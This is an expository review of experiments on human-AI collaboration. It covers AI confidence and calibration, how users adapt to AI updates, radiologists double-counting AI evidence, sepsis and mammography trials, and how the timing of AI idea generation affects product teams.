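The user should accept a recommendation when its probability of being right, p, is at least a − λ/(1 + β). In the paper's main setting, the user is always right (a = 1), λ is 0.5 and β is 1. Solving the task alone is then worth 0.5, and the user accepts any recommendation that is at least 75% likely to be right.

Suppose one AI is 95% accurate on half of the cases and 70% accurate on the rest, or 82.5% overall. The user accepts its answers on the first half and solves the other cases alone, for an average utility of 0.70. A second AI is 95% accurate on 70% of the cases and only 50% accurate on the rest, or 81.5% overall, which raises the user's average utility to 0.78. The second AI is less accurate overall, but its extra errors fall on cases the user solves anyway.

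Bansal and colleagues tested the idea only in simulations, by training classifiers to maximise team utility instead of accuracy. On an artificial dataset built to illustrate the argument, this training lowered a simple classifier's accuracy from 85.8% to 69.3% but raised expected team utility from 0.524 to 0.606 (in the paper's text) or 0.626 (in its results table). It also raised the realised payoff, which counts actual right and wrong decisions, from 0.593 to 0.654.

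The results on real data were much less encouraging. The realised payoff fell in all eight tests, which covered two types of classifier on each of four datasets. On a credit dataset, the retrained simple classifier became so uncertain that users solved every case themselves, and the payoff fell from 0.575 to 0.500.

The paper's method of scoring expected utility helps explain this. It sets p to the probability that the classifier gave to the answer that turned out to be correct. If an AI is 80% confident and right 80% of the time, accepting its answers earns 0.6 on average, but the paper's score is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is less than the 0.5 from solving. Training on this score can therefore discourage useful recommendations. The argument that the location of errors matters is still sound, but these simulations do not provide a reliable way to build a better teammate.

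### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

In the simulated teams, users knew when to accept the AI's answer because it reported its confidence. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how much people gain when that confidence is informative. They call this metacognitive sensitivity and measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

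In the experiment, 110 people watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was most common. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could revise their own answer before learning the correct one. Each person did this 100 times with one of five AIs.

| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity | People's accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
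| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People with the 55% accurate AI scored 11 points higher than those whose AI was 66% accurate but had uninformative confidence. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, but this gap is more than five times its standard error. Smaller differences in the table are less certain.

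Even an ideal user could do worse with the more accurate AI. If the 55% AI's confidence perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, an ideal user would accept the right ones and rely on their own judgement for the rest. Someone who is right 57% of the time alone would then be right about 81% of the time (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.57). If the 66% AI's confidence is uninformative, a user cannot tell which of its answers to reject, and always following it gives 66%. The participants came close to both figures.

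This also fits the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which better probabilities helped people. The 66%-accurate AI with uninformative confidence in effect gives every answer the same 66% chance of being right. The 55%-accurate AI marks nearly every answer as reliable or unreliable, so it provides better information even though it is right less often.

The reversal happens only if the user has some skill, because someone who is only guessing should always follow the more accurate AI. The more accurate AI must also have lower sensitivity, which may be unusual. Across 102 variants of older open language models on a reading test, Li and Steyvers found that accuracy and sensitivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.84. A developer who picks the more accurate model will therefore often get more informative confidence too.

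### Why overstated confidence helped some users

An AI's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right, as the fact-checkers' probabilities did. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that people could do better when the researchers overstated the AI's confidence. Participants dated paintings, matched photographs to cities, spotted sarcasm and guessed people's incomes. They answered first, then saw advice and could change their answers. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants.

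The researchers modelled how people respond to advice, then chose the exaggeration that should help them most. They took the log-odds of the recommended answer, A, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the alternative's, replaced it with αA + β, and converted the result back into a probability. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) reports that the exaggeration raised people's final accuracy by about 2% to 6%, depending on the task. In a British follow-up, accuracy rose by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. Each task had only about 50 participants, split between the two kinds of advice, but the combined American and British improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

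This finding is compatible with that of Li and Steyvers because the exaggeration kept the confidence ratings in the same order. Metacognitive sensitivity depends only on that order, so Vodrahalli and colleagues changed the calibration without changing the sensitivity. People could still tell stronger advice from weaker advice, and they took more notice of all of it.

Paying more attention to the advice helped because it was better than the participants' own judgement. For paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, compared with 64% for people alone, yet they tended to ignore it when it was given with moderate confidence. Exaggerating the confidence made them reject fewer right answers, which lowers w. It also risked making them accept more wrong ones, which raises m, but the benefit outweighs this risk when the AI is rarely wrong.

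In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities from photographs with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when the AI's average confidence was 70%, matching its accuracy, but by only 7.2 points when it was 80% and 6.5 when it was 60%. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. In a second experiment, the researchers told people about the miscalibration and gave them feedback. Most then recognised it, but they became too suspicious of the AI's correct answers, and their results did not improve.

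Calibration is not enough by itself either. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argued in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) that even a perfectly rational person may be unable to make the best decisions using an AI's calibrated confidence if it fits badly with their own. For the two to fit, an outcome should become more likely when both the person and the AI are more confident in it. They tested this in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) with 703 people who guessed the colours of cards.

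Three groups used the same perfectly calibrated AI, but the researchers showed them different cards to vary how well people's own confidence fitted the AI's. When people's first guess was not the best one, those in the groups with a better fit were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess. Adjusting the AI's confidence to suit the group with the worst fit also helped, but only by about two points.

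Exaggerating an AI's confidence can still mislead users, as Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge, and they say the method is not ready for practical use. Their participants received no feedback on individual answers, so they had little chance to discover that the confidence was inflated. Someone who used such an AI every day might learn to discount its stated confidence.

### How quickly people adapt

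The harm from an incompatible update depends on how long people keep following their old rule. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) re-analysed a chess experiment in which the quality of the AI's advice suddenly fell from 80% to 20% after 20 of 30 trials. Participants chose good moves 69.6% of the time in the ten trials before the change, but only 20.8% in the next five and 32.8% in the last five. Their unaided first choices showed no comparable drop, so the bad advice caused the decline.

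Of 48 participants who had done reasonably well before the change, only 8.3% regained at least 90% of their earlier performance by the last five trials. That threshold is demanding because their earlier performance included help from a good AI, and even a person who adapted perfectly by ignoring the bad advice would return only to their unaided level. The experiment also made the AI much worse, whereas Bansal and colleagues made theirs better overall. It therefore shows how slowly people can adjust, but not how much a typical upgrade would reduce their performance.

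People can also be slow to change their reported beliefs about an AI. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) re-analysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people learned whether an AI had been right and then estimated how likely it was to be right in future. The estimate did not change on 67.3% of trials. People were more likely to revise it after a more surprising result, and when they did, the average revision was close to what a statistical learning rule would recommend. Some may have changed their minds too slightly to move the slider, so an unchanged estimate does not prove that they learned nothing.

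Users may also not know they have anything to learn. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which people often kept trusting an AI after an update made it worse. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that people recover more slowly when they cannot see how a model's reasoning has changed. A notice listing the kinds of cases where the new version fails would address this, but Bansal and colleagues warn that developers often cannot summarise the changes in a way people can understand.

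A general warning to be careful after an update could reduce the update's benefit by making people more suspicious of correct advice too. In another dataset that Liu re-analysed, people judged art with an AI's help, and wrong advice lowered their accuracy on the affected cases from 51% to 34%. But the people who best resisted wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right (a correlation of −0.42).

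These experiments don't show how often updates harm decisions in real work. Marvin's errors followed a rule about a few visible features, and players could always give up a few cents for a perfect answer. A doctor doesn't have that option, but can use medical knowledge to notice a strange recommendation even in a case where the AI used to be reliable. Bansal and colleagues also found that people have more trouble learning where an AI fails when the rule has more parts or the errors are partly random. A modern language model's errors rarely follow a simple visible rule, so users may know less precisely where it fails. An update may then invalidate less of what they know, but they may also take longer to find out where the new version fails.

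## Doctors who count the same evidence twice

Someone who knows exactly how accurate an AI is can still misuse its advice if they don't know how much of its evidence they have already taken into account. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. One flag puts the chance of disease at 6.5%. If both flag a patient on separate evidence, the chance is 83%. If both always react to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the AI's flag adds nothing to the doctor's, and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who took the AI's flag as separate confirmation would wrongly be 83% sure.

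Information overlap is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has. Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. Radiologists seem to have made this mistake in one experiment. AI help did not raise their average accuracy, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

### Radiologists with a better reader beside them

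In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists diagnose patients from a set of 324 past cases at Stanford. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the fact-checking experiment.) Every radiologist saw the chest X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probability for each condition, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, used only the X-ray, so the radiologists always had the evidence it used and sometimes had the clinical history as well.

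For each condition, radiologists estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether to treat or follow up. Most saw each patient only once, but another 68 diagnosed the same patients with and without the AI, which showed how its prediction changed an individual radiologist's opinion. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, who had the X-ray and the history but no AI. The main results were similar when the researchers defined the correct answer in several other ways.

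Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but brought the radiologists no closer to the panel on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average distance from the panel by 4%. The radiologists could have gained from the AI, because a statistically optimal combination of its predictions and their own would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

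Average accuracy barely changed because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI predicted with confidence that a condition was absent, but less accurate than they were alone when its prediction was uncertain. The experiment used only one AI, so we can't tell from it whether a better one would have made the radiologists less accurate.

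### Two errors, only one of which explains the harm

Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combined the two opinions using log-odds:

final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds of the radiologist's own opinion).

An ideal reasoner gives full weight to the radiologist's own reading (d = 1) and to only what the AI adds to it (b = 1). Agarwal and colleagues compared this model with one in which radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own, and the second model fitted the data much better. In that model, the radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would deserve (b = 0.26) and their own opinion nearly full weight (d = 0.88).

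Giving the AI too little weight wastes useful information but cannot by itself make decisions worse. A radiologist who moves in the right direction, but not far enough, changes a decision only when an ideal reasoner would change it too. Treating the AI as independent of the radiologist's own reading is more dangerous because it can push the radiologist too far or in the wrong direction.

Suppose 15% of patients have a cloudy area in the lungs. After looking at an X-ray, a radiologist estimates the chance at 60%, while the AI's estimate is 35%. Since 35% is well above 15%, a radiologist who treats it as new evidence becomes more confident. But the AI's lower estimate comes from the same image, so it may be a reason to become less confident. The radiologists' behaviour was consistent with treating the AI's estimate as new evidence. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it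 raised their estimates on average, whereas the ideal reasoner in the researchers' model would have lowered them.

The researchers also sorted the readings by how double counting should affect them. In the roughly one quarter of readings where the theory predicts that the AI will help, the distance from the panel fell by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 22% where it predicts a move in the wrong direction, the distance grew by 0.042. In the rest, where either result fits the theory, the distance grew by 0.032. Weighted by their shares, these effects nearly cancel out, which matches the flat average.

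The evidence for double counting is less direct than the evidence for the flat average. The researchers did not register the comparison of models in advance, and the comparison assumes that the probabilities a radiologist reported capture everything their reading had in common with the AI's. Still, distrust of the AI alone would not explain why its uncertain predictions did harm.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the AI alone or a radiologist alone should decide most cases. For cloudy areas in the lungs, their best policy involves radiologists in only 51% of cases, even when a missed diagnosis is extremely harmful, and in most of those cases the radiologist would not see the AI's prediction. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, later joined the physician Eric Topol in arguing that AI and doctors should have clearly separate roles. Rajpurkar described the field as "stuck between distrust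 and dependence" in a statement from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

### Why more information should not hurt

In classical decision theory, extra information cannot make an ideal reasoner with a fixed goal worse off on average, because the reasoner can always ignore it. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved a more general result: if one source of information is a garbled version of another, anyone who uses information ideally does at least as well with the original, whatever their goal. Hiding an AI's output is the most extreme way to garble it.

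The result doesn't hold for the radiologists because it assumes an ideal reasoner, who knows how the new information relates to what they already know. Agarwal and colleagues had told the radiologists how well the AI performed and shown them 50 examples of its output. From this they could judge reasonably well how often the AI was right, but only poorly how often it erred on the same X-rays as they did.

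Amin and colleagues separate what the AI could contribute from what the person loses by misusing it. For squared error and some similar measures of loss,

gain from AI help = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty.

The marginal value of an AI is how much it would help an ideal reasoner who already had the human's information. It is never negative. For squared error, the behavioural penalty is the average squared gap between the answer that reasoner would give with the AI's help and the answer the person actually gives. AI help does harm when the penalty is larger than the marginal value. An AI can become much more accurate on its own while its marginal value stays the same, if the improvement comes only from information its user already had.

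### A better AI that makes the team less accurate

A small example shows how this can happen. Someone has to estimate a quantity Y, which is 0 on average and has a variance of 1. There are two sources:

s₁ = Y + n₁

s₂ = Y + n₂

The errors n₁ and n₂ are independent, average 0 and have a variance of 1. We assume every variable follows a bell curve. The precision of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The best estimate weights each independent source by its precision and treats the starting knowledge about Y as one more source, with a value of 0 and a precision of 1. The average squared error is then 1 divided by the total precision.

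The human sees only s₁, estimates s₁/2, and has an error of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. The original AI sees only s₂, so its error is also 0.50. A human who sees both s₁ and s₂ estimates (s₁ + s₂)/3, which lowers the error to 1/3, or about 0.333. Correlation neglect doesn't increase the error here because the two sources are independent.

An improved AI now sees both sources and reports their average, A = (s₁ + s₂)/2. The error in A has a variance of 1/2, so its precision is 2. On its own, the AI estimates 2A/3, with an error of 1/(1 + 2) = 0.333. The human knows that A has a precision of 2, but doesn't realise that s₁ is already in it. The human therefore adds up a total precision of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and estimates

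(s₁ + 2A)/4 = (2s₁ + s₂)/4.

This counts s₁ twice. The difference between the truth and the estimate is

Y − (2s₁ + s₂)/4 = Y/4 − n₁/2 − n₂/4,

and its average square is 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 0.375.

| | Error of the AI alone | Error of the human with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI, which sees s₂ | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Improved AI, which sees s₁ and s₂ | 0.333 | 0.375 |

The upgrade reduces the AI's error by a third but raises the team's by an eighth. With the upgraded AI, the human still does better than alone, but worse than with the original AI and worse than the upgraded AI does by itself. Each AI has a marginal value of 0.50 − 0.333 = 0.167, because the team has the same two sources either way. For the team, the upgrade changes only the behavioural penalty, which rises from 0 to 0.042.

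The human in this example works just as hard as before and is right about the AI's accuracy, but is overconfident, since a total precision of 4 implies an error of only 0.25. Copying the AI's estimate would remove the penalty. If the human instead trusted the AI less and gave its evidence only a quarter of its weight, roughly as the radiologists did, the estimate would be s₁/2 + s₂/10 and the error would rise to 0.42.

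### How harm depends on overlap

In the worked example, overlap rises from zero to one half because the AI gains access to a source that the human already uses. This might happen if a system that interpreted laboratory results also began to read X-rays. Amin and colleagues concentrate on a different kind of improvement, in which an AI draws more evidence from the same pool. They argue that it then picks up familiar and unfamiliar evidence in roughly constant proportions, so overlap stays about the same. With λ for overlap, the error of a human who neglects it is

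1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

Here τ₀ is the precision of the starting knowledge, τ_H that of the human's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. For the improved AI above, the formula gives 1/4 + 2/16 = 0.375 again.

If the overlap λ is below one half, the AI always helps, and the team's error keeps falling as the AI improves. Above one half, the AI helps only if its precision exceeds (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H), and a less precise AI can make the team's decisions worse.

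For example, suppose the human has six equally good pieces of evidence, and a weak AI has three, two of which the human already has. The human's error rises from 0.500 alone to 0.507 with the AI. A stronger AI has six pieces, four of which the human already has, so the overlap is still two-thirds. With this AI, the error falls to 0.481. The human still double counts the shared evidence, but the new evidence now reduces the error by more than the double counting increases it.

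Whether the human, the AI or the two together would do best also depends on overlap. With the precisions used in the worked example, Amin and colleagues get the following sequences as the AI improves:

| Overlap | Who does best, from weak AI to strong AI |
|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Human with AI, then AI alone |
| Between 1/2 and 3/4 | Human alone, then human with AI, then AI alone |
| Above 3/4 | Human alone, then AI alone |

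The upper boundary is 1/2 + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)), so it is higher for humans with better evidence. In every row, the AI alone eventually outperforms the human using it, because the human never learns to allow for overlap. An ideal reasoner with any evidence the AI lacks would always improve on the AI's decision.

Under the formula, this mistake can raise the human's error by at most 12.5% over what it would be without the AI, even if the human already has all of the AI's evidence. This limit applies only to someone who judges the precision of both sources correctly, so a person who also overestimates the AI could do worse. Nobody has yet measured overlap across real professions in a way that would show which row of the table each one belongs in.

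Overlap also complicates the reassuring result from the fact-checking experiment, because the experiment's method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability the AI reports. Amin and colleagues point out that this assumption usually fails when people and the AI share evidence. To reduce the overlap, they suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss. They also suggest designing interfaces that separate new information from what the user already has.

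### Doctors who kept part of the AI's treatment plan

Unlike a diagnosis, a treatment involves several decisions, and advice about one could change what a doctor decides about another. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They asked 228 critical care physicians in the US to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctors decided how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

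The AI looked up 100 similar patients in hospital records and suggested the combination of fluids and vasopressors with the lowest death rate. On past patients, its recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' treatments, but not in some kinds of complex case. The experiment used six complex cases, and a panel of five specialists rated every possible treatment without seeing the AI's advice.

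Doctors who saw a single recommendation chose one of the best treatments 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for doctors without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen one of the best treatments only 31.8% of the time. The AI performed much worse than the doctors in these cases, yet there is no sign that its recommendation made their decisions worse.

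Doctors avoided harm partly by adjusting the advice. They tended to accept the AI's plan for fluids and change its plan for vasopressors, which Sivaraman and colleagues attribute to greater uncertainty about fluids. When the advice was poor, the share of decisions that matched it on one part of the treatment and were one step away on the other rose from 25.5% without AI to 38.8% with it. When the advice was good, that share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. The difference between these changes was statistically significant, though the rise under poor advice was not significant by itself (p = 0.09). With poor advice, these nearby plans were also far more likely to be among the best treatments than plans further away.

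The doctors still trusted the AI too much in one respect. The share who chose exactly the plan it recommended rose from 8.0% to 26.8%, with no clear difference between good and poor advice.

The experiment shows that doctors can treat an AI's recommendation as something to revise. They had reason to revise it, because the case descriptions included findings from scans and physical examinations that the AI had not used. Some also said the advice made them reconsider the case, and one wrote that it "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". This resembles the recruiters who spent longer on each application when they had the weaker AI. However, the researchers added the analysis of nearby plans after collecting the data, and six unusually hard cases are a narrow basis for a general rule. The AI also always advised on fluids and vasopressors together, so the experiment doesn't show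 whether advice about fluids alone would change how doctors use vasopressors.

### A mammography trial where AI help worked

The strongest evidence that AI can improve medical decisions comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, an AI first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

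The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the trial's results for cancer detection and workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results, on interval cancers, in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due.

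| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced the number of readings by 44%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* carries the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases", based partly on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. That difference could easily be due to chance, as the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial met its aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

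The increase in the share of cancers found is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but most of it comes from extra cancers found at screening. Per 1,000 women, screening found 1.4 more cancers, while there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers may therefore be ones that would have appeared later or never caused harm. Lund University says most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, so finding them early could still be valuable.

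The AI in MASAI gave radiologists an opinion, as in the chest X-ray experiment, but it also sent a second radiologist to the mammograms that most needed one. This difference probably matters, because a radiologist who counted the same evidence twice could still benefit from it. The trial tested both functions together, so it can't separate the effect of choosing the number of readers from the effect of marking suspicious areas. It also didn't compare a weaker AI with a stronger one.

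Showing radiologists an AI's findings can help even when the number of readers stays the same. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also covers AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram. With AI support, detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, with no significant change in how many women the radiologists called back for more tests. Double counting therefore does not inevitably make AI help fail in radiology.

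The AI's mistakes can still mislead radiologists. In an experiment reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median cancer detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which suggests that they searched less carefully rather than counted evidence twice. The test exaggerated how often such mistakes occur, because the AI missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 mammograms and raised a false alarm in another 14 (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

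Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, prevented this by hiding the AI's results from radiologists during their first reading. If the AI's score was high enough, the mammogram went to a joint discussion even when no radiologist had flagged it. Together, the AI and one radiologist found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, within the study's margin of error. The AI and the radiologist could still make the same mistakes because they examined the same image, but the AI had not influenced the radiologist's first opinion.

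## Product teams that got AI ideas before or after choosing

Holding the AI back at first, as ScreenTrustCAD did, can make the result worse when people have to invent the options as well as judge them. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked student teams to design products and gave some of them an AI assistant for 15 minutes. Teams that had the assistant while collecting ideas produced more creative proposals than teams without AI, but teams that had it while choosing among their ideas showed no clear improvement.

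The same AI gave teams ideas either before or after the screen, the step where a team compares its options and discards most of them.

### One assistant, five schedules

The experiment took place in early 2026 with 444 students at a Chinese university, in 148 teams of three. Each team had to combine two everyday objects, such as a refrigerator and a calendar, into one or more creative and feasible products. Teams spent 15 minutes searching for as many ideas as possible, 15 minutes selecting and developing the best ones, and 10 minutes reviewing their proposals. They could communicate only by chat. The assistant, DeepSeek V3.2, answered each member privately, so the others saw its ideas only if that member shared them.

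Huang and colleagues randomly assigned the teams to five groups of 29 or 30. One group had no AI, one had it only during search (early access), one only during selection (late access) and one throughout. The fifth had early access with a reminder under every answer that the AI's output was only a starting point. Four experts rated every proposal without knowing which team or group it came from. Originality made up 70% of the creativity score. The rest was split equally between how useful and feasible the product was and how well the team had worked it out. A team's score is the average for the proposals it submitted.

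| AI access | Creativity score | Ideas in the team's drafts after search | Of these, the team's own | Proposals submitted | Submitted text from before the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.39 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 22% |
| Early | 4.88 | 19.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 71% |
| Early, with reminder | 4.71 | 13.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 51% |
| Late | 4.52 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 5% |
| Throughout | 4.87 | 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 32% |

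Teams with early access to AI scored 0.49 points higher than teams with no AI. Teams with late access scored 0.13 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance (95% interval −0.19 to 0.46). Late access therefore gave only about a quarter of the gain from early access, but the experiment does not show that it was worse than no AI. Teams with access throughout did as well as those with early access, so using the assistant during selection did not visibly hurt teams that had already searched with it.

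Teams with early access scored 0.36 points, or 0.62 standard deviations, higher than teams with late access. The difference was statistically significant after the preregistered correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.048), but not after two stricter corrections (p = 0.09 and 0.11). The experts agreed with one another only modestly, but all four gave higher scores to the early-access teams than to the late-access teams.

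The results also varied between tasks. On the refrigerator and calendar, late-access teams scored 0.44 points below teams without AI, while on the other two tasks they scored about 0.4 points above them. Each group had about ten teams per task, so chance could have produced this pattern.

The two groups' assistants also had different instructions. During search, the assistant had hidden instructions to provide as many ideas as possible. During selection, it had hidden instructions to refine features, evaluate market potential and help pick the best solutions. Huang and colleagues argue that this difference is part of what late access means in practice, since a company would set up an assistant for the work at hand. But the comparison changes both the timing and the instructions, and late-access teams might have done better or worse with an assistant set up for brainstorming.

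### Where the ideas went

The researchers traced ideas through the teams' drafts, chats and final documents by matching text. Early access to the assistant multiplied the number of written ideas by five, to 19.8, and nearly all the extra ones came from the assistant. The teams' own written ideas fell by two-thirds, from 3.9 to 1.3. Teams then cut the pool to about three proposals. The 19.8 figure may overstate how many options they seriously considered, because a member could add several at once by copying a list from the assistant.

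Late-access teams reached the screen with as few ideas as teams without AI, but only 11% of their earlier ideas reappeared in the final document, compared with 32% for teams without AI. A check that also recognised rephrased text gave a similar result, so the assistant had not just reworded the teams' ideas.

Late-access teams started searching for new ideas again, as well as developing the ones they had. During the 15-minute selection stage, they used 29% of their questions to ask for new ideas, or about four per team, compared with 11%, or about one per team, for teams that had the assistant throughout. Both groups had the same assistant with the same instructions during this stage, and which teams had already used it was decided at random. Part of the gap came from late-access teams pasting in the task when they first used the assistant, but it was still 21% against 9% after the researchers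 excluded each team's first three questions.

Late-access teams submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI. Of the assistant's late ideas, 9.6% entered the final document without appearing in the team's chat, compared with 3.9% of its early ideas. The difference was smaller but still significant among requests of the same type.

The data do not establish that late searching lowered quality by leading teams to submit extra proposals. Among teams that had the assistant during selection, those that asked for more new ideas did not submit significantly more proposals. Within each group, teams that used more of the assistant's text did not get lower ratings.

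### Why an early idea could be worth more

Huang and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which human and AI ideas have the same mean quality, μ. A team thinks of n ideas and keeps the best k. With early access, it chooses from n + a ideas, where a is the number the AI adds. With late access, it chooses k of its own ideas and then adds r ideas from the AI without comparing them with the rest.

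M(n) is the average quality that the team can expect from the best k of n ideas. The team also has a fixed amount of working time, B, which it divides equally among its proposals. Each proposal gains h(e) in quality from an amount of work e, with diminishing returns. An assistant that is available late can help with this work, which is like adding an amount β to the team's time. The advantage of early over late access is then the sum of three terms:

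screening premium: M(n + a) − M(n)

dilution of quality: r/(k + r) × [M(n) − μ]

dilution of development: h(B/k) − h((B + β)/(k + r))

The screening premium is the benefit of choosing from a larger pool. Dilution of quality occurs because the late ideas are average, while the team already chose its own proposals over others. Dilution of development occurs because the team spreads its time over more proposals, though this term can become negative if the assistant helps enough with the work.

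In the model, skipping the comparison makes sense. Comparing a new idea with the others takes time that the team could use to work on its proposals, and that time is most valuable when little is left. In the model's numerical example, a team compares a new idea only if about half of the selection stage remains. A team that skips the comparison keeps the idea because it expects some credit for each proposal. The real teams also had reason to expect this because the researchers had told them that quantity would count a little.

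We can roughly estimate the first two terms by assuming that quality follows a bell curve and that a team keeps its best two ideas. On average, the best two of 4 ideas are 0.66 standard deviations above the mean, and the best two of 20 are 1.64 above it, a difference of 0.98. Huang and colleagues estimate from the ratings that one standard deviation equals 0.47 points. The screening premium is therefore 0.98 × 0.47 = 0.46 points, close to the 0.49 that early access added.

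A late-access team that kept two unscreened ideas beside its two screened ones would lose half of its 0.66-standard-deviation gain from screening, or 0.16 points. A team that replaced all its own ideas would lose 0.31 points. The late-access teams mostly replaced their ideas, yet they scored no lower than teams without AI. Either their original screening had achieved little, or the assistant's help with development made up for the loss. Their proposals got somewhat higher ratings for development than those of teams without AI (p = 0.07), which fits the second explanation.

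Some evidence also supports the first explanation, and it casts doubt on the whole account. The experts rated proposals from before the screen no higher than those added after it, even within the same team. If teams were good at picking their best ideas, the proposals that passed the screen should have been better than the later ones. The calculation of the screening premium assumes that teams pick perfectly, so its close match with the observed gain may be partly luck. Early-access teams also had longer to work on the AI's ideas, which could explain some of their advantage.

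The screen always came at minute 15, so the experiment can't fully separate its effect from the effect of time. The results from teams with access throughout are evidence against time alone as the explanation. These teams had the assistant during the same minutes as the late-access teams, but used it mainly to develop proposals and scored higher. Huang and colleagues suggest varying the screen's position and the time on the clock separately.

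### What counts as a better result

How well late access works depends on whether the team needs good proposals on average or one excellent proposal. Compared with no AI, late access raised the score of a team's best proposal by 0.43 points (p = 0.001), and early access raised it by 0.65. The gap between early and late access was smaller than for the average proposal and no longer clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.055). Submitting more proposals gives a team more chances of a high score, so some of the improvement over no AI would appear even if the typical proposal were no better.

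A company that rewards teams for producing more proposals would also see value in late access. If the score included a bonus of just 0.1 points per proposal, late-access teams would do significantly better than teams without AI. They would need a bonus of 0.46 points per proposal to match early-access teams.

AI judges did not detect the disadvantage of late access to AI. Huang and colleagues had ten language models, including GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, score the proposals with the experts' rubric. Like the experts, the models scored proposals higher when teams had access to AI. But they scored early and late access almost equally, with late access ahead by 0.08 standard deviations, whereas the experts put early access ahead by 0.59. The models deducted less for each extra proposal, but this explains only a small part of the disagreement. Most of it arose because the models did not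 give the late-access proposals the lower ratings for originality and usefulness that the experts did.

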